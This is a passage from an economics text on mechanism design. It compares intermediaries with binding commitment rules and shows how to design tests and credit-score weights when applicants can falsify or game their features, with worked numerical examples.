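The problem also changes if the informed parties act on the recommendations. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study competing firms that report private information to a mediator, who then recommends a price to each. Their example is software such as RealPage's, which used rival landlords' data to recommend rents. A firm can misreport and then ignore the price it receives, so the designer must deter the two together as well as each alone. In their model of price competition, firms cannot share anything useful about their costs through the mediator. They can share information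 about demand, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

### Why two decisions are a special case

Whitmeyer's result that an intermediary matches a binding rule when there are only two decisions has a short proof.

Suppose the decision maker has two options, a₁, which he would choose with no information, and a₂. The intermediary recommends whichever option the best binding rule would have required. That rule is at least as good for the decision maker as always taking a₁, because he could have bound himself to always take a₁.

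The receiver cannot gain by disobeying only one of the recommendations, because he would then take the same action whatever he heard. If he takes a₁ when he hears "take a₂", he always takes a₁, which is no better for him than following the best rule. If he takes a₂ when he hears "take a₁", he always takes a₂, which is no better than always taking a₁, since a₁ is his choice when he knows nothing.

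Whitmeyer extends the result to any number of senders, since the argument doesn't depend on how many there are. Economists often assume that a principal who hears from several informed people can commit to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a policy or convict a defendant. Whitmeyer's result means that the principal only needs to commit to hearing one recommendation based on everything they sent.

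Whitmeyer proves that in two-decision games with an intermediary, public news about the sender never lowers the receiver's average payoff. In the four-type example described earlier, an intermediary who can adapt the rule to the new beliefs keeps the receiver's payoff at about 0.82 instead of letting it fall to 0.69.

Before relying on the result, a designer should check that the receiver has no evidence of his own about the case and that he gets nothing from the sender's message except information. A receiver with his own evidence can follow the recommendation when the two agree and ignore it when they don't, instead of always taking the same decision. The second assumption fails if, for example, an employer promises a promotion to anyone who finishes a difficult project, and he profits from the project but would rather not promote anyone. Once the work is done, he will ignore advice to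 promote, because by always refusing he keeps the benefit of work that people did only because they expected to be promoted.

Obedience also guarantees only that the receiver does at least as well as he would with no information. In *Mediated Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) call an outcome obedient if the receiver is willing to follow it. They find that if all senders want the same decision, a mediator can bring about every obedient outcome whenever each type has a piece of evidence that only she can show.

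A mediator can also produce the outcome the sender likes best. Suppose 100 of 300 applicants deserve approval and all 300 can prove whether they do. If they show their evidence directly to the receiver, he makes no mistakes. But a mediator working for the applicants could recommend approval for all 100 good ones and 100 of the 200 bad ones, and recommend rejection for anyone who withholds her evidence. Half of the recommended applicants are good, so the receiver is just willing to approve them. He is then right about 200 of the 300, the same number as if he had rejected everyone without seeing any evidence.

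### What a third decision changes

With three possible decisions, the receiver can disobey one recommendation and still follow the others. Whitmeyer illustrates the problem with a game in which the sender's quality is either 0 or 1 and the receiver wants his decision to match it.

Suppose 60 per cent of senders have quality 1 and the rest have quality 0. A sender wants the decision to be 0.75 above her true quality, and her loss is the squared distance from that target. She reports 0 or 1, and a false report adds 0.1 to her loss. The receiver can choose 0, 0.6 or 1.

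A sender of quality 0 loses 0.5625 if the decision is 0, 0.0225 if it is 0.6 and 0.0625 if it is 1. Under the best binding rule, the receiver always chooses 1 after a report of 1, so a false report would cost a low-quality sender 0.0625 + 0.1 = 0.1625 in total. To keep her honest, he has to make an honest report equally good for her. He does this by choosing 0.6 after some reports of 0, with a probability w that solves

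0.5625 − 0.54w = 0.1625

This gives w = 0.74, so his accuracy loss is 0.4 × 0.74 × 0.36, or about 0.107. He could also reward honesty by sometimes choosing 1, but each such choice would be a bigger mistake, and he would have to make it more often.

An intermediary can't copy this rule. It recommends 0.6 only after a report of 0, so a receiver who hears "0.6" knows that the sender's quality is 0 and chooses 0. Senders foresee this, and those of low quality report 1. The two-decision proof doesn't carry over because the receiver disobeys "0.6" but still follows "1", so he still uses his information, and uses it better than the rule allows.

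The intermediary can get the receiver to follow the recommendation by also giving it to some good senders. The receiver is willing to choose 0.6 if at least 30 per cent of the senders who get that recommendation have quality 1, since 0.3 is halfway between 0 and 0.6. Solving the linear program with this obedience condition gives a rule that recommends 0.6 after 76 per cent of reports of 0 and 22 per cent of reports of 1. Exactly 30 per cent of the senders who get the recommendation then have quality 1. The loss is 0.130, higher than under the binding rule because some good senders now get a decision that is too low.

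The next table repeats the calculation for other sets of decisions, with everything else unchanged.

| Decisions available | Receiver sees the report | Intermediary | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 0, 0.6 or 1 | 0.240 | 0.130 | 0.107 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.240 | 0.120 | 0.048 |

Having more decisions to choose from helps the receiver in every regime, but it helps him far more if he can bind himself. When he can choose any number from 0 to 1, the best binding rule is to choose 1 after a report of 1 and about 0.35 after a report of 0. Without commitment, he would not choose 0.35 for a sender he knew to be worth 0. The best intermediary recommends 0.3 after every report of 0 and after two-sevenths of the reports of 1, and recommends 1 otherwise. Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has this full range of decisions in this game, the best binding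 rule is always strictly better than the best intermediary.

With three decisions, a binding rule doesn't always do better than an intermediary. If fewer than a quarter of senders had quality 1, the best binding rule would never use 0.6. The receiver would choose 1 after a fifth of the reports of 1 and 0 in all other cases, and he would follow the same advice from an intermediary. A binding rule does better when good senders are common enough that he wants to choose 1 for all of them, because he then has to reward bad senders for being honest.

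*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) finds a much larger gap. It studies a principal who can commission a public study and then hears from an interested adviser. In its main example, the principal's expected loss is 0.0243 if she commits only to the study and 0.0067, or 72 per cent lower, if she also commits to how she will act. No intermediary filters the advice in either case, so the gap measures what a binding rule adds to a well-chosen study.

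### Harsher and softer standards of evidence

Many yes-or-no decisions depend on whether a noisy score passes a fixed standard. In *Testing under Information Manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun study a manager who commits to such a standard before candidates prepare for a test. He sees the score himself, so he is committing to a decision rule.

In one example, scores run from 0 to 1. A fit candidate scores below s with probability s², and an unfit candidate who makes no effort does so with probability s. If the unfit candidate makes effort e, at a cost of e²/2, her probability of scoring below s falls to (1 − e)s + es². Each unit of effort therefore raises her chance of passing by s − s², so she chooses e = s(1 − s).

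Her effort is greatest when the standard is 0.5, because extra preparation hardly matters if nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. A manager who wants to discourage her should therefore move his standard away from the middle. If most candidates are fit, the standard is already low, and he should lower it further. If most are unfit, he should raise it.

The table gives the best standard and the share of wrong decisions when the fit candidate's readiness is fixed, as above, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

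| What the manager does | 40% of candidates unfit | 60% of candidates unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without a test | 40.0% wrong | 40.0% wrong |
| Uses the standard he finds best after the fact | 0.31, 35.2% wrong | 0.82, 39.0% wrong |
| Commits to a standard | 0.27, 35.1% wrong | 0.87, 38.8% wrong |
| Commits to a menu | 0.31, 34.3% wrong | 0.82, 38.3% wrong |

In this example, committing to a standard changes the standard noticeably but prevents very few mistakes. The menu does better. The manager lets each candidate either take the test or admit that she is unfit, in which case he hires her with a fixed probability without testing her. When 60 per cent of candidates are unfit, that probability is 19 per cent. An unfit candidate who took the test would be hired 20 per cent of the time, but she would first have to pay for her preparation, so she is willing to accept a slightly lower chance.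 The manager gains because he hires fewer unfit people.

Both promises are hard to keep. A manager with a standard of 0.27 has to hire people he can see are probably unfit, and with the menu he has to hire some who have told him they are unfit. But he has only two decisions, so by the earlier argument a testing agency could apply the standard, or run the whole menu, and tell him only "hire" or "reject". When 60 per cent of candidates are unfit, about 53 per cent of those the agency recommends under the menu are fit, so he follows its advice.

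The adjustment reverses if the effort that matters is the fit candidates'. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun give the example of qualifying exams in graduate programmes, where good students gain a lot from studying and poor ones may gain little. The manager now wants to encourage effort, so he moves the standard towards the middle. He is harsher than the evidence warrants when most candidates are fit and softer when most are unfit.

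Commitment benefits the manager and both kinds of candidate whenever it lowers the standard, but makes candidates worse off when it raises the standard. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun suggest that drug regulators might have reason to be lenient with promising drugs, since leniency reduces the incentive to manipulate trials. They note that some drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved with its "breakthrough" designation showed limited efficacy in later trials. These approvals fit their model but are weak evidence for it, because a regulator might approve such drugs for many other reasons.

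### Tests that senders can falsify

In the manager's problem, effort only shifts the odds of a good score. Sometimes a sender can choose the exact result, as carmakers did with software that lowered emissions during official tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how to design a test when the sender can secretly falsify its inputs. The designer commits only to the test, which turns results into reports, and the receiver then approves or rejects as he likes.

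They find that the obedience condition makes no difference, because any best test does at least as well as no test, and obedience requires nothing more when the receiver has only two decisions to choose from. A designer who could also dictate the receiver's approval rule would gain nothing by doing so.

Suppose the sender's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2. The receiver gains that quality if he approves her and 0 if he doesn't, so he would like to approve her whenever it is above 0. Approval is worth 1 to the sender, and raising her measured quality by d through falsification lowers her payoff by C·d/(1 + d), where a larger C means a larger loss.

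With C = 2, raising a result by 1 costs a sender 1, which is exactly what approval is worth to them. If the pass mark were 0, everyone with a quality between −1 and 0 would cheat to reach it, and the receiver would gain 0.3 on average. If the designer instead sets the pass mark at 1, senders between 0 and 1 cheat to reach it, but nobody below 0 finds cheating worthwhile. The receiver then approves exactly the senders he wants to approve and gains 0.4 on average.

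Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and prove that every optimal test relies on it. Asking senders to be truthful would be a mistake here. If good senders just above 0 could pass honestly, bad senders just below 0 could pass with very little falsification. Setting the pass mark above the real standard makes falsifying not worthwhile for bad senders, but good senders then have to falsify too. For a sender with a quality of exactly 0, this uses up the whole value of approval. A designer who cares about this waste would choose a different test.

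When falsification is cheaper, the designer runs out of room to raise the pass mark, since quality stops at 2.

| C | Pass mark | Approved at the pass mark | Approved just below 0 | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.400 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 0.393 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 0.306 |

With C = 1.3, a sender just below 0 could reach the top mark at a falsification cost of 0.87 and gain 0.13. The designer stops her by giving her a 13 per cent chance of approval for an honest result. With C = 1, even the worst senders would gain by faking a mark that guaranteed approval. The designer therefore recommends approval for only 80 per cent of senders at the top mark, which deters senders below −2 from faking it but also turns away some good senders. If falsification were free, this kind of test would be useless.

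These results assume that the receiver can't see how much a sender has falsified. If he can, an approve-or-reject recommendation may no longer be the best report. The designer does better with more grades, arranged so that each grade is worth less to the sender the more he sees her falsify.

### Approving by score

Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), a preliminary draft, compares three degrees of commitment. With a test, the designer fixes how scores become reports, and someone else decides. With a score-based rule, the designer fixes the decision for each submitted score. With a general mechanism, the designer also asks the sender about herself, and her answer affects which score she must submit and how that score influences the decision.

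If senders differ only in quality and the decision is to approve or reject, the test is enough. This has been proven for falsification costs that rise in proportion to the change in the score and for costs that rise with its square, though the second case also requires a standard condition on how quality is distributed. With squared costs, small changes cost so little that some unworthy senders also falsify under the best test. When quality is spread evenly between −2 and 1 and falsification costs are low enough to prevent perfect sorting, a sender with a quality of −0.5 submits a score of 0.25.

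The test is not always enough when senders also differ in something that the score doesn't measure. Their example is a college whose applicants either like football or don't, and have either high or low scores, with all four types equally common. The college gains 4 from admitting a football fan with a high score, 3 from a fan with a low score and 2 from a non-fan with a high score. It loses 1 from admitting a non-fan with a low score. Faking a high score costs a student 1, which is also what admission is worth to the student.

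If the college admits only students with high scores, low-scoring fans are willing to fake a high score and other low scorers are willing not to. The college then admits exactly the students it wants. But suppose it also dislikes making students waste effort, and counts two-thirds of the square of a student's expected cost as its own loss. Its loss is then 0.67 for each low-scoring fan.

It can do better by asking low scorers whether they like football. It admits everyone who says yes, but makes a randomly chosen three-quarters of them produce a high score first. It admits a quarter of those who say no and asks nothing more of them. Either answer is then worth 0.25 to the student, so she has no reason to lie. For one student of each kind, the college loses 0.375 from wasted effort and 0.25 from unwanted admissions, a total of 0.625. (The draft uses one-sixth instead of two-thirds, but at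 that value simply admitting high scores is better.)

Perez-Richet and Skreta conclude that commitment can be valuable even with only two decisions. The college needs more than a test here, because it has to act on what students say about themselves, but it doesn't have to make the promise itself. An admissions service could ask the questions, demand the scores and send the college a list of students to admit. Only one in thirteen of the students on the list would be a low scorer who doesn't like football, and since the college couldn't tell which, it would admit them all.

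### A rule of thumb

| Decision | Is it enough to control information? | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, and the receiver wants only to judge the sender correctly | Yes, if he has no evidence of his own | The recommendation alone |
| Yes or no, and he also profits from the sender's effort | Not always | A recommendation, after checking that he wouldn't rather always refuse |
| Three or more separate options | Sometimes | The best binding rule's decisions, if he would follow each one. Otherwise, some better senders mixed into the recommendation he would disobey |
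| A matter of degree, such as the size of a loan | Usually not, but it can recover much of the gain | A score coarse or muted enough that he doesn't want to correct it |

A designer should count postponing the decision as one of the options. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who can hire a worker, fire him or keep him on probation while testing him. If she could commit, she would use the same test throughout. Without commitment, she almost always uses tests that can produce only passes or only failures, so keeping a worker on probation is a different problem from hiring him or turning him away.

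## Setting the weights of a score when features can be manipulated

A bank that buys a credit score gets a number that combines several features of the borrower, and uses it to decide how much to lend and at what rate. The designer of the score has to choose how much weight to give each feature, knowing that borrowers will adjust the ones that count most. Ball models this choice and shows that a decision maker who sees only a well-designed score usually decides more accurately than one who sees all the features.

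### The model

The sender has a quality θ, such as her creditworthiness, and several features. Feature j has a natural level ηj, the value it takes if she leaves it alone. Natural levels are correlated with quality but need not equal it, whereas in the one-feature model η was the quality itself. The sender can shift feature j by an amount dj, so an observer sees

xj = ηj + dj

Shifting feature j by dj costs the sender dj²/(2δj), where δj is her distortion ability for that feature. Only she knows her abilities and the natural levels of her features. For example, a consumer can lower her credit utilisation, the share of her credit limit that she uses, by spreading her spending over several cards, which does not make her less likely to default.

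The intermediary sees the features and reports a score,

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

using weights that it has fixed in advance. The receiver sees the score and chooses a decision y as close to θ as he can. The intermediary also wants y to be accurate. Ball suggests thinking of it as a monopolist that sells scores and keeps a fixed share of what they are worth to the buyer, and offers FICO, the dominant American credit-scoring company, as an approximate example.

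If the receiver adopts the score as his decision, the sender distorts each feature in proportion to its weight and to her ability to distort it, as in the one-feature model:

dj = bjδj

### What the receiver loses when he sees every feature

Without an intermediary, the receiver observes each feature as ηj + bjδj. As in the one-feature case, he can subtract the distortion that is common to all senders but not the part that varies between them.

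Let βj be the weight the receiver would put on feature j if nobody distorted anything, and let δj be a sender's ability to distort that feature. Under these weights, distortion adds the sum of βj²δj to the decision, and the receiver loses nothing only if this sum is the same for every sender. Ball assumes that a sender who is good at distorting one feature is not systematically bad at distorting another, so differences in ability cannot cancel across features. The condition then requires all senders to be equally able to distort each feature that carries weight.

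Without commitment the receiver again ends up at a fixed point, now with one equation for each feature:

b = reg(θ | η₁ + b₁δ₁, η₂ + b₂δ₂, …)

where reg stands for the coefficients from a regression of quality on the features. Ball proves that exactly one set of weights solves these equations, provided that distortion ability is unrelated to quality and to the natural levels.

The equations become simple if each natural level is quality plus an independent error, ηj = θ + εj. Let quality have a variance of 1, and let σε and σδ be the standard deviations of a feature's error and of senders' ability to distort it. Among senders of the same quality, feature j then has a variance of

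vj = σε² + bj²σδ²

The first part is natural noise and the second is noise from distortion. A regression weights each feature in inverse proportion to vj, and the fixed point reduces to

bjvj = 1 − B for every feature

where B is the sum of all the weights.

Doubling the stakes, meaning how much the sender cares about the decision, has the same effect as doubling everyone's distortion ability. The receiver responds by changing his weights, but Ball proves that when distortion abilities vary on every feature, this never fully makes up for the extra distortion.

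### What changes when he sees only the score

A receiver who hears a score of 40 asks what the average quality is among senders who score 40. If the answer is 40, he follows the score. For this to hold at every score, a regression of quality on the score must have a slope of 1:

cov(s, θ) / var(s) = 1

This is the obedience condition for a score. The constant b₀ only corrects for average distortion. Without an intermediary, the receiver has to be willing to use the weight on each feature, but with an intermediary, he only has to be willing to use the total score. The designer therefore has one equation to satisfy and several weights to choose.

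A receiver who sees only the score cannot correct its weights. With two features, all the combinations that give the same score lie on a straight line. The receiver learns which line the sender is on, but not where she is on it. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. A sender with features of 70 and 40 scores 36, and so does a sender with 60 and 60. Even if the receiver knows that the score gives the first feature too little weight and the second too much, he cannot raise his estimate of the first sender and lower his estimate of the second, because he cannot tell them apart. With three features the line becomes a plane, and the same reasoning applies.

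On a graph with b₁ on one axis and b₂ on the other, the pairs of weights that satisfy the obedience condition form a closed curve through the origin, where the score is constant and carries no information. If the designer picks weights inside the curve, the receiver reacts to the score more strongly than recommended, and if the weights are outside it, he reacts less strongly. The fixed point lies on the curve because a receiver who would not change any of the weights would also follow the score as a whole, but it is rarely the best point on the curve.

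### Finding the best score

The accuracy loss is the variance of s − θ, which equals

var(s) − 2cov(s, θ) + var(θ)

Obedience makes var(s) equal to cov(s, θ), so the loss is var(θ) − cov(s, θ), and the designer wants the covariance to be as large as possible. Because distortion ability is unrelated to quality, only the natural levels contribute to it. The problem is therefore to maximise

bᵀΣηθ = b₁cov(η₁, θ) + b₂cov(η₂, θ) + …

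subject to the obedience condition, which written out is

bᵀΣηη b + (b∘b)ᵀΣδδ (b∘b) = bᵀΣηθ

Here Σηη and Σδδ are the covariance matrices of the natural levels and the distortion abilities, Σηθ is the vector of covariances between natural levels and quality, and b∘b is the vector of squared weights. The weights are squared because each one affects both how much distortion occurs and how much that distortion changes the score. Ball shows that the problem has a unique solution.

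When errors are independent, the covariance is B, the sum of the weights. The accuracy loss is then 1 − B, so the designer looks for the obedient score with the largest total weight. On the graph, scores with the same total weight B lie on a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees. The best score is the point where this line, moved outwards, last touches the curve.

For a given total, the best score also contains the least noise. If another way of dividing the same total produced less noise, that score would be more reliable than it must be for the receiver to follow it, and the designer could scale up all the weights to gain accuracy.

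This explains why the fixed point can usually be improved. Suppose the designer starts there and moves a small weight e from feature 2 to feature 1. The total stays the same, and the variance of the noise in the score changes by about

2e(σδ₁²b₁³ − σδ₂²b₂³)

The natural noise drops out because the receiver has already balanced everything except how his weights affect what senders do. Shifting weight in one direction or the other reduces the noise unless the two remaining terms happen to be equal.

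Ball proves that, in general, the best score is strictly more accurate than full disclosure. The exception is when the weights at the fixed point are all the same multiple of the weights that would be right if nobody distorted. Distortion has then blurred every feature in equal proportion, so shifting weight between them gains nothing. With independent errors, the exception requires σε³/σδ to be the same for every feature. This holds for two identical features, and also for a feature with σε = 1 and σδ = 1 and another with σε = 2 and σδ = 8. Changing any one of these numbers slightly breaks the equality.

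With a single feature the exception always applies, because the receiver knows b₀ and b₁ and can work out x from the score b₀ + b₁x. To hide any information, an intermediary with only one feature to report has to use something other than a linear score, such as the waiter's coin or a set of bands.

### Which features get too much weight

At the best score, the quantity

σε²bj + 2σδ²bj³

is the same for every feature. At the fixed point it was σε²bj + σδ²bj³. The factor of 2 is the whole difference between the two. It also appeared in the equation for the best binding weight, and for the same reason: the designer allows for the extra distortion that a higher weight provokes.

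Suppose the receiver could look at the features after senders had responded to the score. He would weight each in inverse proportion to vj. Comparing the score's weights with his gives a ratio proportional to

(1 + q) / (1 + 2q)

where q = bj²σδ²/σε² is the feature's noise from distortion divided by its natural noise. The ratio falls as q rises, so the features with the largest share of noise from distortion are the ones the score underweights. It must overweight others to compensate. If it underweighted all of them, the receiver would react more strongly than the score recommended, and it would no longer be obedient.

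The ratio q depends on the weights, which the designer has not yet chosen. Ball's rule uses only σε and σδ. Ranking the features from highest to lowest σε³/σδ also ranks them from most overweighted to most underweighted. The cube arises because senders distort a feature very little when it gets little weight. If distortion is small, the weight bj on a feature is roughly proportional to 1/σε². The standard deviation of its distortion noise is bjσδ, so relative to the natural noise σε it is roughly proportional to σδ/σε³.

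Under this rule, the best score can overweight a feature even when it is noisier than another and senders differ more in how well they can distort it. Suppose feature A has σε = 1 and σδ = 1, and feature B has σε = 2 and σδ = 4. Then σε³/σδ is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the best score gives A about 2 per cent less weight than the data warrant and B about 6 per cent more. The score can overweight B because B's absolute weight is still much lower than A's, so low that distortion adds little to the noise B already has.

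Frankel and Kartik conjecture that a credit score should put relatively more weight on the length of a borrower's credit history than on her current utilisation rate, if the history is harder to manipulate. Under Ball's rule, the conjecture is right if the two features are equally precise, but it may be wrong if utilisation is a much noisier predictor than history.

A designer can estimate q, like k in the one-feature model, by comparing a feature's variance before and after it begins to count toward the score. The increase in variance is the noise from distortion, and the earlier variance minus the variance of quality is the natural noise. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else changed in the meantime.

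The gain varies widely. With features A and B, the best score reduces the accuracy loss only from 0.4775 at the fixed point to 0.4772, which would hardly justify setting up an intermediary. The gain is larger when the features have opposite strengths. If one feature is noisy but senders can barely distort it (σε = 1, σδ = 0.1), and the other is precise but some senders can distort it far more easily than others (σε = 0.1, σδ = 2), the loss falls from 0.292 to 0.277, or by about 5 per cent.

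The ranking by σε³/σδ applies only if the errors in different features are independent. When they are correlated, the best score may give a feature a negative weight. In one of Ball's examples, both features are positively correlated with quality, but the right weights before any distortion are 7/3 and −2/3. The second feature shares part of its error with the first, so subtracting some of the second cancels part of that error.

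### When a feature becomes harder to fake

A receiver who sees all the features can be worse off when senders become more alike in how well they can distort one of them. In the example with the negative weight, doubling the variance of senders' ability to distort the second feature reduces his loss, though only from 4.3167 to 4.3165. This cannot happen with the best score. If abilities become more alike, the designer can scale up all the old weights by the same factor until the receiver is again just willing to follow the score, and the new score is more accurate.

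Making a feature harder to fake may also not reduce faking. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) studies markets that reward people according to a metric they can game. If the metric sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, making it partly less gameable increases gaming when the gameable part accounts for most of its variation. This happens because people have little reason to game a metric that nobody trusts, and the improvement increases trust faster than it reduces opportunities for gaming. If the metric only ranks people for a fixed number of places, such as seats at a college, the same improvement always reduces gaming. Designers who make one feature of a credit score harder to fake should therefore recompute its weight and not assume that gaming will fall.

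### Why adding noise does not help

Ball proves that adding a random error to a score does not improve it as long as the expected score is a linear function of the features, even though the waiter's coin made the receiver better off.

The sender in his model cares only about the expected decision. If the intermediary adds random noise with a mean of zero to every score, an extra unit of feature j still raises her expected score by bj. She therefore distorts as much as before, and the receiver gets a less informative score.

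Noise could still be useful in one way. If the weights are so low that the receiver wants to react more strongly than the score recommends, enough noise will make him content to follow it. But the designer can get the same result by raising the weights. With noise of variance z, the obedience condition becomes

var(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …) + z = cov(s, θ)

and the loss is still var(θ) − cov(s, θ). Any noise takes up room that the designer could have used for higher weights, which increase the covariance. The best z is therefore zero.

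The argument fails if senders dislike risk, since random weights make distortion less attractive. It also fails if the decision is a yes or a no, because the sender's reward is no longer proportional to how far she moves a feature. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) considers a designer who announces two classifiers and picks one at random for each applicant. In one constructed example, the qualified applicants form a cluster and the unqualified ones form a ring around it. The best single classifier of the type the paper allows gets 43 per cent of decisions wrong, because most unqualified applicants can move far enough to cross its boundary. An even mixture of two gets 34 per cent wrong, because many unqualified applicants can move far enough to fool either classifier but not both at once, and fooling one works only half the time. On three real datasets,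 mixtures of two decision trees also did better than the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard.

### How far the assumptions carry

Ball considers only linear rules, and this restriction matters. With a single feature and no intermediary, he constructs an equilibrium in which the receiver accepts two exact values of the feature and gives a very low decision to anyone who shows a different one. Every sender then moves to one of the two values. If the values are far apart, small differences in natural level greatly change how hard it is to reach the higher one, and this effect outweighs differences in distortion ability. A sender's choice therefore reveals almost exactly whether their natural level is above average. If natural level and quality are the same and spread evenly over a range, knowing whether each sender is above average removes three-quarters of the loss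 from treating everyone as average. When abilities are uneven enough, no linear rule comes close to this, even a binding one.

Ball does not think this equilibrium is realistic. Senders must hit a value exactly, the receiver must measure it without error, and senders must be unable to stay away. But it means that the best linear score is not necessarily the best score, so an intermediary might achieve more than the small gain in the A and B example.

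Other work finds that rules with flat stretches can be better than straight lines. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) study a planner who can commit to a rule for allocating scarce places and who also counts the applicants' costs. When places are available for a fixed share of a large population, the best rule gives applicants near the cutoff a random chance, so they have no reason to inflate their signals. Applicants slightly above them can then get in with less effort, and the planner gives up little because everyone near the cutoff is about equally deserving. Under this rule, no applicant distorts by a small positive amount, whereas almost everyone does under Ball's score. Part of the difference comes from the cost of faking. In Li and Qiu's model, this cost rises in proportion to the lie, so a flat enough rule stops faking altogether, but under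 Ball's squared cost the first bit of distortion has almost no cost.

The assumption that distortion ability is unrelated to quality also matters. If the two are correlated, the covariance between score and quality gains a term for each feature, bj²cov(δj, θ). When better senders are also better at distorting, some of the distortion is a sign of quality, and the case for underweighting weakens. But in Frankel and Kartik's one-feature model, the best binding weight rises with the correlation if k, their measure of how open the feature is to manipulation, is above 3/4, and falls with it if k is below 3/4.

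Distortion in Ball's model is pure waste. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan 2025) shows that the best design changes when candidates can really improve. Its decision maker wants candidates who meet two criteria and above all wants to avoid accepting anyone who doesn't. If candidates can only fake, the best design uses tests stricter than the true criteria and gives them in a fixed order. A fixed order makes faking easier, since a bank, for example, can buy liquid assets for the first test and sell them before the second. But the strict tests keep out unqualified candidates, and the easier procedure lets more qualified ones pass. If candidates respond by really improving, the best tests match the true criteria, and the decision maker should give both at once so that candidates have to meet both criteria together. For a score, the equivalent question is whether a borrower who pays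 down her debts to raise it also becomes a safer borrower.

Ball's intermediary shares the receiver's aim, but it must still commit to weights that it knows will not give the best estimate from the features it sees. Otherwise it would report its best estimate, which would bring back the fixed point. *Simple Communication* (Bizzotto and Hancart, 2025) finds that commitment matters even when nobody manipulates anything. In its model, an expert who wants exactly what the decision maker wants has to summarise several facts in one number, and both do worse if the expert cannot commit to a scoring rule.

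Finally, senders in the model know the weights. Some scoring companies keep theirs secret in the hope of reducing manipulation, but Ball points out that secrecy can help or hurt. It helps if it reduces every sender's return from distortion equally. If senders form different beliefs about what counts, they will distort by different amounts, and those differences cause the harm. Secrecy may not last, either. Geary and Gouk find that hiding a fixed classifier can beat randomising while applicants act alone, but loses its advantage once they pool a small number of observations. Pooling does not weaken randomising over published classifiers, because applicants have nothing left to learn.

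*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) narrows the case for secrecy further. People can rarely game a feature that tracks quality closely. Relying on a feature that tracks quality badly already leads to the rejection of so many deserving people that a change in behaviour may well correct a mistake. Gaming can do harm when a feature tracks quality moderately well, but such features also give deserving people the most room to correct a wrong result. A designer who wants to hide the weights should therefore be able to explain why people are more likely to game the score than to correct a mistake.

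## A worked example: full disclosure, a score and a binding rule compared

An employer wants to set each applicant's starting salary to match their quality, which has a variance of 1 across applicants. Applicants complete a take-home assignment and a short supervised quiz. The assignment measures quality precisely, with an error variance of 0.1, but some applicants can get far more outside help than others, so the variance of distortion ability is 10. The quiz is noisier, with an error variance of 1, but nobody can fake it, so its variance of distortion ability is 0. The quiz is a limiting case, because few real features are impossible to fake.

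The employer may see both marks, or a testing agency may combine them into a score and pass on only that. Let b₁ be the weight on the assignment, b₂ the weight on the quiz and B their sum. Once applicants have responded to the weights, the accuracy loss is

(1 − B)² + 0.1b₁² + b₂² + 10b₁⁴

The first term covers the differences in quality that the rule does not pass on, the next two cover the natural errors in the marks, and the last covers the noise from distortion.

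With these numbers, Ball's conditions for each regime become short enough to solve on a calculator.

| Regime | Conditions on the weights |
|---|---|
| Naive rule | b₂ = 0.1b₁ and b₂ = 1 − B |
| Full disclosure | b₂ = 0.1b₁ + 10b₁³ and b₂ = 1 − B |
| Best binding rule | b₂ = 0.1b₁ + 20b₁³ and b₂ = 1 − B |
| Best score | b₂ = 0.1b₁ + 20b₁³ and B² + 0.1b₁² + b₂² + 10b₁⁴ = B |

Under full disclosure the two conditions combine into 10b₁³ + 0.6b₁ = 0.5, and under the binding rule into 20b₁³ + 0.6b₁ = 0.5. For the score, one can find b₁ by guessing a value, working out b₂ and comparing the two sides of the obedience condition. If the left side is smaller, the guess is too low.

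| Rule | b₁ | b₂ | Quality differences missed | Natural error | Distortion | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiz only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Naive rule | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 4.823 | 4.906 |
| Full disclosure | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.343 |
| Best score | 0.266 | 0.404 | 0.108 | 0.171 | 0.050 | 0.329 |
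| Best binding rule | 0.258 | 0.371 | 0.138 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.326 |

Rounding puts some rows out by 0.001.

The naive employer expects a loss of 0.083. Once applicants know that the assignment carries ten times the weight of the quiz, he loses 4.906, almost five times what he would lose by paying everyone the same.

Under full disclosure, distortion raises the assignment's noise from 0.1 to 1.09. This makes it slightly less reliable than the quiz, so he has learned to give it slightly less weight. The assignment is still well worth reading, because the quiz alone would leave him with a loss of 0.5.

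The agency moves weight from the assignment to the quiz. This adds more of the quiz's natural error to the score but halves the noise from distortion, and the loss falls by about 4 per cent. Full commitment to a binding rule would cut the loss by 0.0165, or about 5 per cent. The score achieves 0.0134 of that reduction, or about four-fifths.

If the agency published the binding rule's weights as its score, the employer would not follow the score exactly. Knowing how applicants behaved, he would find that quality rises by 1.08 for every point of the score, so he would move each salary about 8 per cent further from the average than the score recommends. Applicants would foresee this and distort a little more. In equilibrium, the effective weights would be 0.275 and 0.395 and the loss would be 0.3297, against 0.3294 for the best score. A designer who has already worked out the binding rule can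 therefore scale up its weights until the employer is willing to follow the score, and the loss will be almost as low as with the best score.

### What a look behind the score costs

After applicants have responded to the score, the noise variance is 0.81 for the assignment and 1 for the quiz. The assignment is now the better measure, but the score gives it only two-thirds of the quiz's weight. An employer who then saw both marks would put a weight of 0.38 on the assignment and 0.31 on the quiz, and his loss would fall to 0.309.

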